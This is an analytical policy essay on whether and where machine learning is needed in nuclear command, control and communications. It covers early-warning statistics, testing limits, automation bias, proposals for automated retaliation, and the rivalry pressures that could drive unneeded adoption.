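# Pressures to adopt AI in nuclear forces, and the risk of adopting it where it is not needed

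## Nuclear command systems and where AI is reported in them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system through which a state's leaders learn of a possible nuclear attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. It includes satellites, radars, telephone lines and aircraft, as well as the procedures and people that make them work. The United States is replacing much of its NC3, parts of which date from the Cold War, while its armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for many other purposes. Officials, engineers and arms-control researchers disagree about how much AI belongs in nuclear forces.

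Much of that argument is about danger, since a fault in a nuclear command system could help start a nuclear war. There is also the question of whether AI is needed. A government might use AI for a nuclear task because a rival appears to be doing so, or because the new technology attracts funding and advances careers, even when an older, better understood method would work at least as well. Unneeded adoption is hard to recognise without knowing what these systems do, what machine learning would change in them and how far it has already been adopted.

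### One warning and one order

The American system is by far the best documented. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) follow the Pentagon in dividing the system's work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them, which includes training and upkeep. They expect these functions to become hard to tell apart in a crisis.

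Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Satellites and radars rely on different physics, so an effect that causes an error in one is unlikely to cause the same error in the other. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes this independent confirmation, called "dual phenomenology", as a requirement of the system. The sensors and the analysts who judge whether an attack is real make up early warning.

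Officers then hold a first conference call to assess the data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a second call brings in the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Each call follows a script. In 1979, a false alarm set off by a training tape went no further than the first conference. The whole process must fit into 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile, by Hays's estimate, and into a few minutes for some missiles fired from submarines or from closer by.

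In the United States, only the President can authorise nuclear use. A military aide carries a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment, and the President proves his identity with codes on a card before choosing among prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre, working with STRATCOM, turns the choice into a short encrypted order. It sends the order over several routes at once, including satellite links and aircraft that trail long antennas. The aircraft transmit very low frequency signals that reach submarines under water. Crews check the order against sealed codes, and no one can act on it alone. Most US weapons also have an electronic lock that opens only with an authorised code.

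How much a state relies on early warning depends on its launch policy. Launch on warning means firing after an attack is detected but before it lands. A government can also wait for the first detonation, or absorb the whole attack before responding. US plans contain elements of all three, and the US government deliberately keeps its preference vague. A state prepared to wait can accept slower and less certain warning than one that intends to fire within minutes, which is one reason the same software could be more useful to one nuclear power than to another.

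Other states arrange authority differently. In a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) cites research indicating that Chinese orders would probably pass straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands. In India, only a Political Council under the Prime Minister can authorise nuclear use.

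All this equipment has to meet a requirement that American officials call "always/never": the weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and never go off by accident or without that order. These aims conflict, because an extra lock or a second signature makes an unauthorised launch less likely but can also delay or block a valid order. Warning systems have the same problem, since a detector sensitive enough to catch every real attack will raise more false alarms, and a less sensitive one may miss an attack. Speed, which vendors of AI tools most often promise, is only sometimes an advantage in these systems. Hays points out that the designers of the locks on the weapons deliberately slowed the process to leave time for human oversight.

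### Written rules and fitted behaviour

Nuclear command systems have used computers almost from the start. In the 1950s the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, which connected early-warning systems with the centres directing fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Radars to detect ballistic missiles followed in 1961 and infrared warning satellites in the 1970s. Early-warning systems still use what Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls semi-automated technologies to detect and track possible launches, so nuclear planners today are seldom deciding whether to use machines at all.

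The way the machine gets its behaviour has changed. In conventional software, people write the rules. A simple launch detector might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves in a way that fits a rocket. If the alert is false, an engineer can follow the inputs through the rules, find the step that went wrong and change it. Large programs of this kind can be very tangled, and they fail too, but in principle someone can trace the path from input to output.

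Machine learning builds a program from examples. For a launch detector, engineers would gather many recordings of heat sources, each labeled "launch" or "something else". The program starts as a general formula with adjustable numbers, perhaps thousands or billions of them. A training procedure repeatedly runs the examples through the formula, measures how far its answers fall from the labels, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The finished detector is that set of numbers. Engineers don't write its rule themselves, and they often can't tell from the numbers what rule it follows. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are built with the same general approach from enormous quantities of text.

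Machine learning works well where people can recognise something but cannot write down how they do it, such as telling a missile launcher from a lorry in a satellite photograph. It is weaker on unfamiliar cases. Testing can show how often a trained system errs on inputs that resemble its training examples, but is much less informative about inputs that don't. Correcting a fault may mean retraining the system, which can change its behaviour elsewhere.

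"AI" is a looser term than either of these, and people often apply it to ordinary automation. Missile guidance, for example, can look intelligent without using AI. The American Minuteman III steers by a sophisticated inertial navigation system, which Saalman reports does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. The submarine-launched Trident II manoeuvres in flight so that star sightings can correct its course, but Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on that missile.

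### What the United States is replacing, and the bill

Cortino and Murphy count over 250 components in American NC3. The services added parts as new threats appeared, and no one designed the system as a whole. The last significant upgrade came in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration doubted that the system would survive a large nuclear war. After the Cold War, the United States turned its attention to counterterrorism and delayed renewing the system. STRATCOM's commander has been responsible for the condition of the entire system only since 2018.

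Replacements are now under way for most of the parts that matter:

- The Navy plans to replace its E-6B aircraft, which relay orders to submarines, with the E-130J in the late 2020s. The Air Force expects a successor to its E-4B flying command post in the mid to late 2030s.
- New infrared satellites will take over missile warning. Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract and hires the subcontractors), pushed the first launch back to 2026, and two further satellites to watch the polar region should follow from 2028.
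- A new constellation, Evolved Strategic SATCOM, should replace the present protected communications satellites by the 2030s.

The latest Congressional Budget Office projection, CBO (2025), puts the cost of modernising command, control, communications and early warning at $79 billion from 2025 to 2034. That is about a twelfth of the $946 billion it expects the United States to spend on nuclear forces in the decade. The projection lists separately $357 billion for operating and sustaining the forces as a whole, and a $129 billion allowance for programmes exceeding their budgets. The $79 billion is therefore not the full cost of NC3, nor is it an estimate of spending on AI, though AI could be introduced during the modernisation.

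That opening comes mostly from upgrades to basic equipment. Many NC3 components began as analogue equipment, and the Pentagon is only now moving them to digital designs. Digital systems can take new software, but they are also vulnerable to cyberattack in ways the old hardware was not. Hays describes the new communications satellites as designed with later AI integration in mind, and expects future networks to use machine learning to merge data from many radars and satellites, though both uses are still only planned. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that STRATCOM is also forming an "NC3 Innovation Alliance" to bring in companies and universities, which gives outside suppliers another way to offer AI and other products.

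### What the public record reports

Saalman's survey, published in February 2026, is the fullest recent attempt to list AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States. It draws on official documents, technical papers, press reports and company material, which differ greatly in their weight as evidence. The table sorts some of the more specific entries by origin and status.

| Country | Reported use | Who reports it | Status |
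|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Modelling, manufacture and monitoring of the warhead stockpile | Department of Energy | In use |
| United States | OpenAI models for scientists at the national laboratories | The company, through the press | Announced January 2025 |
| United States | Sensor pods with AI for the B-52H bomber | Air Force | Planned in 2023 |
| United States | NC3 terminals, leadership conferencing, nuclear certification | Saalman, from an Air Force list of focus areas | Potential use |
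| China | Predicting the path of hypersonic gliders | Press | Research |
| China | Recognising small objects in images from the Jilin-1 satellite | Press | In orbit since 2022, no stated nuclear role |
| China | Decision aids on the H-6N and H-20 bombers | Saalman's inference | Unconfirmed |
| India | Production of missiles, including the Agni series | Head of a state laboratory, through the press | In use in manufacturing |
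| India | Faster image processing on Rafale fighters | Press and industry | In service, no stated nuclear role |

The best-documented uses of AI in the survey are the furthest from the decision to fire. Designing warhead parts and checking the stockpile for defects are nuclear work, but like streamlining a missile factory, they lie outside the path that a warning or an order takes. Most of the remaining uses fall under two of the five NC3 functions, force management and situation monitoring. No official document in the survey confirms that machine learning is used today in American missile warning or in transmitting launch orders.

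Official American statements are consistent with this. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, with a human in the loop for important actions. The field calls this decision support, meaning tools that summarise information or propose options to a person who decides. Cotton also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that little AI had been adopted by then, at least in the core systems.

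China has published less official information. A November 2025 white paper lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the aims of China's nuclear force but gives few details. More detailed information comes mostly from procurement notices and newspapers. Chinese military units have ordered software for satellite image analysis, cyber warning and reading foreign documents, and the armed forces reportedly use the DeepSeek language model for non-combat support tasks. Any of this could help a nuclear force, but none of it shows that China's nuclear force uses AI.

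Saalman's wording also varies on whether AI is already in use. In the executive summary, under the heading of AI in nuclear systems, she writes that China "has integrated" precision guidance in the DF-26 missile. In the chapter itself, she writes that AI pattern recognition "would" enhance the missile's ability to hit moving ships. The entries on the American B-52H are similarly loose. They include drones that photograph the aircraft's skin for maintenance crews, and a hardened communications unit with a 5G network and cloud computing, which need not involve machine learning at all. Saalman acknowledges that the exact nature of the AI is not always available, but counting the entries will still give an inflated total.

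India's government hardly discusses AI in nuclear forces. A 2022 report from its Department of Defence Production covers military AI from robotics to logistics but never uses the word "nuclear". Most of the Indian debate comes from academics and retired officers.

Later reports on the United States differ more in tone than in substance. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though they see some progress in NC3 cybersecurity. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is more alarming and relies on job advertisements. General Dynamics sought an AI engineer to work at STRATCOM on simplifying command and control, and Lockheed Martin sought a researcher at its headquarters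 to bring AI into the deterrence mission. The advertisements are good evidence that contractors expect such work and are staffing for it, but not that a system has entered service. Contractors can also hire for this work while it remains a low priority for the Pentagon.

There is much less evidence on countries outside Saalman's three. SIPRI's earlier country-by-country survey dates from June 2020, which is old for this field. Discussion of Russia often returns to Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to get a launch order through if an attack had killed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, cites it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as proof that worry about machines and nuclear launch is old. Perimeter is a case of automation, though, and it is not publicly known whether Russia has since added machine learning to it. Britain handles the same problem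 with letters from the Prime Minister telling submarine captains what to do if all communication is lost.

France also flies the Rafale, and the French company Thales supplies the image processor on India's aircraft, but the reports again concern reconnaissance. There is almost no specific evidence on Pakistan. No nuclear-armed state has published a list of the machine learning systems in its nuclear forces.

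Secrecy accounts for much of this. Even in the United States, the most open of these states, the rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified, so outsiders cannot check what standards a machine-learning component would have to meet before it was installed. Official information on alert levels is also classified, and details of modern weapon locks are not public. China explains its nuclear principles more readily than its command arrangements. Indian diplomats, in Saalman's experience, have refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. For most of the chain between sensor and launch crew, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a system missing from the public record does not exist or is already in use.

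## How to tell whether a nuclear task needs machine learning

Secrecy hides most of what has entered service, but anyone can still ask whether a given nuclear task calls for machine learning in the first place. Five questions help to find the cases where a simpler means would do at least as well, once one counts the risk of failure:

1. What is the problem, stated without naming a technology?
2. What else would solve it, such as conventional software, another sensor, more staff or a change of policy?
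3. Do recorded examples exist of the thing the system has to recognise, from conditions like those it will meet?
4. Can someone check the output against the truth?
5. What does a failure cost?

Whether a nuclear task needs machine learning depends on the problem and on what other methods could solve it. Even if the task does need it, machine learning may not be able to meet that need at a tolerable risk. That depends on the data available, how well the system can be checked, and how serious a failure would be.

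Most published guidance deals only with the risk of using AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025) lists six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less dangerous: mistakes do little harm; commercial firms are pursuing something similar, so there is experience to draw on; people have time to review the output; there is a known right answer ("ground truth") to compare it with; the rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails; and an independent mechanism can limit the worst consequences. Lin does not weigh these on a single scale, but suggests that policymakers look at how many hold.

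An application can meet all six of Lin's conditions and still be a waste of money, so Lin goes too far in writing that the more conditions an application meets, the likelier it is to make sense. For example, a model could predict when the galley ovens on the Air Force's four E-4B command aircraft would break. It would be harmless, easy to check and easy to switch off, but a mechanic with a spare oven would do just as well. Conversely, machine learning may be the only good way to pick a manoeuvring missile out of radar clutter, even though that task meets few of the conditions.

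### Maintenance, launch orders and intent

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part shortly before it fails. The older method is a fixed schedule, sometimes with conventional software that raises an alarm when a reading such as vibration passes a set level. Machine learning can improve on this where a fleet logs many failures of the same part, since the warning sign may be a combination of readings that no engineer has written down. Mechanics can check a prediction by opening up the part they removed and looking for wear. Lin treats predictive maintenance as a good place to gain experience, and cites the Air Force's choice of an AI-based maintenance program as its system of record in 2023. The Air Force can easily test whether a particular bomber needs machine learning by running the model beside the old schedule for a year, then comparing the spare parts used and the days spent on the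 ground.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery. He also warns that human fallibility does not mean AI is always the right answer.

Authenticating a launch order does not need machine learning, because the crew's sealed codes either match the message or they don't. Conventional cryptography can determine by exact rules whether a message carries a valid code. A trained model would give only a probability, and a launch crew needs a definite answer. There is also no hidden pattern for a model to learn. Using one would add a new source of error to a check that already works, and an error could block a valid order or help to carry out a false one.

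It is less clear whether sending the order needs machine learning. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, argue that AI could move messages through the available pathways while an enemy interferes with them, at speeds no human could match. People are certainly too slow for this, which is a reason to automate it, but not necessarily with machine learning. Conventional routing software has steered traffic around broken links for decades, and sending each order by several routes, as is done now, also helps. Machine learning would be worth using if an enemy's jamming changed too quickly for fixed rules to keep up, which engineers could test in exercises.

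Lin thinks AI might also help control who gets near the weapons, by recognising authorised people from traits such as the way they walk and by flagging worrying items in staff records for a person to review. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department by McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), describes how a faulty biometric lock could keep authorised staff away from the weapons or let strangers in.

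Inferring an adversary's intent is the weakest candidate for machine learning. Suppose a rival moves its missile launchers out of their garages. It could be an exercise, a precaution or preparation for an attack. Governments rely on analysts, diplomats and hotlines to work out which, and often get it wrong. Lin nevertheless considers intent a poor fit for AI, because the judgement is subjective and there is no clear right answer to test it against, and a government may not learn the truth for decades.

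Training data is also missing. McDonnell and colleagues point out that crises and wars are rare and mostly unlike one another, so nearly all the data comes from peacetime competition, when the same action can mean something quite different from what it means in a crisis or war. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that data from other kinds of crisis would not fill the gap, because a system trained on it would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war. In peacetime, when analysts have days to discuss its suggestions, a model could still offer explanations they had overlooked. Its errors would then do little harm, and the analysts would still make the judgement.

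### The best case for need

The argument for machine learning is much stronger for sorting sensor data, and one of the best statements of it comes from O'Brien (2019), an opponent of automated nuclear command. *Whither Skynet?* reports that in 2014 the US Navy was using as little as 5% of the data its sensors collected, and that only about a fifth of what its analysts could retrieve was relevant to their task. In 1966 the CIA's inspector general was already complaining that collection systems were swamping the analysts.

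O'Brien's example is a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*. In 1962 American intelligence photographed it loading at a naval base on the Kola Peninsula, a known storage site for nuclear warheads where civilian ships seldom docked. Later photographs showed it unloading in Cuba, just before the missile crisis. CIA analysts did not connect these photographs until January 1963. Before then, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island without knowing what the photographs suggested about the warheads there.

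More analysts or a good card index might have made the connection in time. But someone first has to recognise the ship in each photograph, and there are now far more photographs than people can look at. Machine learning suits that step well because pictures of ships are plentiful, an analyst can look again at any match, and a mistake usually wastes some time. Once the ships are labelled, an ordinary database query, which needs no machine learning, can list every ship seen at both ports.

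Early warning is harder to judge. In their 2019 article *America Needs a Dead Hand*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had both taught nuclear command and strategy for the US Air Force, stress the threat from new missiles. Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile follows a path that a computer can work out from a few radar readings. A hypersonic glider can turn on the way to its target, and a cruise missile can fly low and use the terrain to hide from radar. The article cites an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

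Software that could follow such weapons, or reject false signals sooner, would be valuable. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings. Saltini and colleagues expect that combining data from many sensors would reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster. Messmer thinks the time gained could help leaders de-escalate.

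Unlike software, the people who watch the screens also get tired. Lowther's reply to critics, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), adds stress, groupthink and bias to the list of human failings, and fairly objects that sceptics demand a perfection from AI that they never ask of people. But officers can have automated help without machine learning, since the warning satellites of the 1970s already recognised missile plumes automatically. Shorter shifts and a second crew also reduce tiredness. For low-flying missiles, the problem may be too few observations. As Lin notes, machine learning finds patterns in existing data but cannot supply new facts, so no software will find a missile that the radar never detected.

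Estimates of how much of NC3 could use machine learning show where it would fit, not whether it is needed. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) identified 99 American NC3 systems from public sources and interviewed specialists in AI and in nuclear command. About 39% of the systems seemed plausible candidates for deep learning, the form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks. These included equipment for signal processing and for voice and data links. Applying that share to the highest available count of NC3 systems, 240, Reiner and Wehsener suggest that more than 93 might be involved. The lowest count, 107, would give about 42. None of the designers they interviewed said they intended to use deep learning in these systems.

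### What an alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a better classifier (a program that sorts events into categories) could add to early warning. Suppose a warning system observes 10 million ambiguous events, such as heat flares, reflections and satellite launches, and one of them is a real attack. If the system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of other events, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms and, very probably, one true alarm, so any given alarm has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real.

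Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

odds after = (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 1 ÷ 10,000

Now suppose a contractor offers a classifier with the same detection rate and a tenth of the false alarms. It would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 1 in 1,000. Alternatively, the operators could keep the old software, add a second, independent sensor as good as the first, and treat an event as an attack only if both sensors report it. The second sensor would also report only 0.1% of the 10,000 false alarms, or about ten, so an alarm would be real about 1 time in 11. However, the pair would detect only about 98% of real attacks, because either sensor might miss one.

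| Arrangement (invented figures) | False alarms in 10 million events | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | About 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| One sensor, better classifier | About 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent sensors | About 10 | About 1 in 11 |
| Two sensors, with 1% of the first one's false alarms also affecting the second | About 110 | About 1 in 110 |
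| Two independent sensors, one with the better classifier | About 1 | About 1 in 2 |

A country with one kind of sensor would gain far more from adding a second kind than from better software. The United States already has both infrared satellites and radars, so the last row is more relevant to it. In that row, the classifier raises the figure from 1 in 11 to 1 in 2. A third independent sensor of the same quality would raise it to about 99 in 100, but a new network of satellites or radars can cost billions of dollars. A government could reasonably buy the software first if it had good evidence that the software performed as promised.

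The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If 1 in 10,000 such events during a severe crisis were an attack, an alarm from just one sensor would be real about 1 time in 11. A model fitted to peacetime data has peacetime odds built in unless its designers find a way to supply new ones.

These results depend on errors being independent, and the fourth row shows how quickly a shared cause of error spoils them. Infrared satellites and radars rely on different physics, but their data can pass through the same computers. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 training-tape alarm for a real attack, since a realistic tape reproduces what every sensor would show. Someone had to look outside the sensor data to see that the alarm was false.

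An enemy can also deliberately create a shared cause of failure. *Prove It Before You Use It*, a 2023 article on warning and retaliation by Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, describes malicious code hidden in the supply chain and false data fed into warning computers. With machine learning, the satellite software and the radar software may also fail on the same real missile if engineers train both on the same simulated ones. Reiner and Wehsener ask how confirmation by two kinds of sensor would be affected once many linked systems depended on deep learning, because errors could build up from one system to the next.

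### What testing can establish

Missile launches are infrequent, so Falcone and colleagues expect engineers to simulate much of the training data using intelligence about foreign weapons. If the intelligence is wrong, the model will learn the mistake. It might also fit known Russian and Chinese missiles so closely that it misclassifies a new North Korean one, and engineers would have few real launches to test it on.

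Data is scarcer for some events than for others. Warning sensors constantly record harmless events, so engineers have plenty of data for measuring false alarms. Test launches and space rockets show what a single launch looks like. But no one has a recording of a large nuclear attack, which would involve decoys, jamming and damaged sensors.

The rule of three in statistics gives the amount of testing needed to show that errors are very rare. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. This is because, with an error rate of p, the chance of n error-free trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. Showing an error rate below 1 in a million therefore takes about 3 million error-free trials. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to roughly 4.7 million trials. A system that handled 100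 ambiguous events a day would need 82 years to reach 3 million.

Testing alone cannot support even a modest claim about detection. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of real attacks, its builders would need about 300 recorded attacks, all of them detected. They can simulate 300 attacks in an afternoon, but trials from one simulator all share its assumptions, so they are not independent evidence about real attacks. The same arithmetic applies to testing conventional software, but engineers can also read its rules and reason about inputs they have never tried.

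*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes borrowing a method from nuclear power. American regulators decided in 1986 that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states could commit to keeping the risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. No one could observe a rate that low, so analysts would estimate it from an event tree, which maps each step that could turn a fault into a disaster. If an AI system reported a missile that wasn't there, for example, they would multiply the chance that backup systems fail to correct the error by the chance that the operators fail to notice it. But multiplying separate failure rates assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and Saltini and Pan accept that confident figures may be impossible.

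The operators are the least independent part of the chain because of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Falcone and colleagues explain that early warning encourages this bias because attacks almost never happen. A system that reports no attack will be right day after day, and its users will come to think it more accurate than it is. A program that always answered "no attack" would be useless, yet in the invented example above it would be right 9,999,999 times out of 10 million.

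The bias gets worse as people have less direct access to the evidence. An officer who reads radar returns can form an opinion of them. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who used to check alarms against the raw data, but whose new software no longer shows it. The sergeant has less than two minutes to report and cannot check an alarm independently, because the software's output is the only information available.

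Shanahan expects time pressure and extreme stress to make people more likely to trust the system too much, and worries about leaders who don't know that AI shaped the intelligence they are given. Lin describes a chain of command that is fully automated from the satellites to the confident recommendation the leader receives, yet would technically keep a human in the loop. Saltini and Pan note that some operators may make the opposite mistake and distrust the system so much that they hesitate when its warning is right. Either way, buyers should not count a human check as a full safeguard unless the human has independent information and the time to use it.

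### A proposal for automatic retaliation

In a 2019 article, Lowther and McGiffin went well beyond proposing better warning. They called for the United States to consider an AI-based command system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry out the chosen one. They said it would differ from the Soviet Perimeter system because it would assess the incoming attack itself. The system was meant to deter an enemy that hoped to strike before the president could respond, since the enemy would know that the response would come anyway.

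Stated without the technology, the problem is that an attack might kill or cut off the president before an order went out. The article lists three responses that do not require AI. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could improve its intelligence about enemy preparations and be ready to strike first. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin admit that each of these has serious drawbacks, and that the AI option does too. One of AI's drawbacks is that nuclear war can't be learned through repeated play, the way a program can learn the board game Go. They also concede that having only six minutes would remain a fundamental problem even with AI.

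O'Brien replied within weeks, first disputing that the threat had grown. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time to move or give orders, although they would know less about where it will land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach a headquarters in Nebraska, and submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Even if the threat had grown, O'Brien argued, there were better understood remedies: mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure, written instructions for submarine captains like those the British use, and an Air Force One that could refuel in flight to keep the president aloft longer.

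These remedies protect the president's ability to give an order. Lowther answered that they might not be enough. Modernised communications would not necessarily shorten the time needed to detect an attack and decide on a response, and they might not survive cyber operations, electromagnetic pulse or the new missiles. O'Brien had also doubted that software could cope with ambiguous or deceptive data. Lowther expected AI's limitations to shrink within ten years, and AI has improved greatly since, so this objection is weaker than it was. But better models still do not make up for the lack of data from real attacks.

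A change of policy can do more than new equipment because it removes much of the need for speed. In September 2019 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal called "decide under attack" by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded North American aerospace defence. After a warning, the president could order a delayed response. Falcone and colleagues later developed the idea. Submarines and land-based missiles might prepare while the bombers stayed on the ground. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, and the forces would carry it out if the president died or lost contact. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which suggest that hundreds of American silo missiles would survive a first strike, so waiting would not leave the United States disarmed.

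An enemy might exploit the delayed order by faking an attack convincingly across several systems and then cutting communications, so that no one could cancel the strike. Falcone and colleagues reply that the delay leaves time for more evidence, including whether any weapons have landed, and that other channels should still be working if the attack was fake. Their policy would reduce the harm from a false alarm, while Lowther and McGiffin's automatic system would increase it.

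*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks in 2024, restates its two authors' earlier proposal in more detail. Soon after taking office, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president whichever of these responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis, the system would authorise the response itself. Infrared and radar would both have to confirm a launch. Within each component, several algorithms of different design would have to give the same answer. If they disagreed, the system would bring in a person.

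The independence problem applies to those algorithms too. Different designs can make different mistakes, but they can all give the same wrong answer if they learn from the same simulated attacks or receive the same false signal. Lowther and McGiffin compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. Falcone and colleagues had used the same image a year earlier to argue that rushed launch decisions make the holes more likely to line up.

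Several useful parts of the 2024 plan do not need machine learning. Conventional software, or an officer with a printed list, can match an attack to a prepared response. Lowther and McGiffin rightly complain that presidents take no part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision without having practised it. Rehearsals would fix this without new software. Machine learning could plausibly help read infrared data faster, and a government could test that separately, with no link to the launch order. The delayed order addresses the threat that the president might die before deciding, and it does not require a machine to judge whether the attack is real.

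## Fear of falling behind rival states

A government may consider AI because it worries about lacking something a rival has, even if it has no particular task for it. In March 2025 Major General Ty Neuman, who directs strategic plans at the US Air Force command for bombers and land-based missiles, told a symposium that if the military did not consider AI, "then we're going to lose". TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Neuman also saw uses for AI in processing a growing volume of data quickly and in finding the fastest and safest route for an order. He therefore had reasons apart from rivalry, and he spoke of considering AI, not adopting it. But his warning about losing would apply equally to any technology a rival might have, whether or not the military had a task for it.

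A rival sometimes gives a government a real task, such as tracking the rival's new hypersonic gliders. But a government can also feel pressure to adopt AI in response to a report of a rival's AI programme, even when it has no new task for AI to do.

### From a report to a programme

In international relations, a "security dilemma" is a situation in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in nuclear forces. They argue that "fear of being left behind" may push a state to automate more.

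The fear of falling behind starts with uncertainty about rivals' progress. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software inside a command post, so foreign analysts often can't tell how far a reported AI programme has got.

Officials then have a reason to assume the worst, because underestimating the rival may lose them a war, while overestimating it wastes money. Su and colleagues add that fear of failing to detect a stealthy or very precise strike can drive wider and faster use of AI. A rival's future capabilities are even harder to disprove than its present ones. Su and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which described growing Chinese and Russian worry that technology for tracking mobile missile launchers would, once mature, threaten their ability to retaliate.

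Matching a rival's AI is easy to explain to a minister, but it may not deal with the threat. If a rival uses AI to find missile launchers, the state that owns them needs to hide them better or move them more often. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also cited by Su and colleagues, warned that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines. It proposed adding missiles that travel by road, a response that doesn't require AI in the command system.

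Finally, the rival sees the new programme, cannot tell how far it has got, and responds based on its own worst-case assumptions. Su and colleagues' most worrying example is the conflict of May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster. Software might well process the radar data sooner, but Pakistan would still have had to make that judgement, because radar does not reveal what is inside a warhead.

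Su and colleagues' American example is weaker. They write that in 2025 the United States withdrew new restrictions on its use of AI out of concern about China, but the rule governed exports of AI chips and models, not military use. They accept that its withdrawal did not necessarily affect nuclear forces.

### A two-state example

A simple model shows how two governments could both adopt AI that neither needs. Without knowing what the other will choose, each must decide whether to use machine learning for a nuclear task that conventional software already does well. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

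| This state's choice | If the rival refrains | If the rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 0 |
| Adopt | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is that neither state adopts AI, because the old software works and neither takes on new risks. A state that adopts alone scores 3, because it has paid for a system it did not need and added a new way to fail. If both adopt, both carry that risk and each faces a more nervous opponent. A state that refrains alone scores 0, because its government believes, rightly or wrongly, that it would be at a serious disadvantage.

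Let p be the chance that the rival refrains. The expected payoffs are:

refrain: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

adopt: 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Refraining is better only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above two thirds. A government that saw a 60% chance of its rival refraining would expect 2.4 from refraining and 2.6 from adopting. It would adopt the system even though the rival would probably refrain and both would prefer that neither had it. At 80%, refraining would be better, by 3.2 to 2.8.

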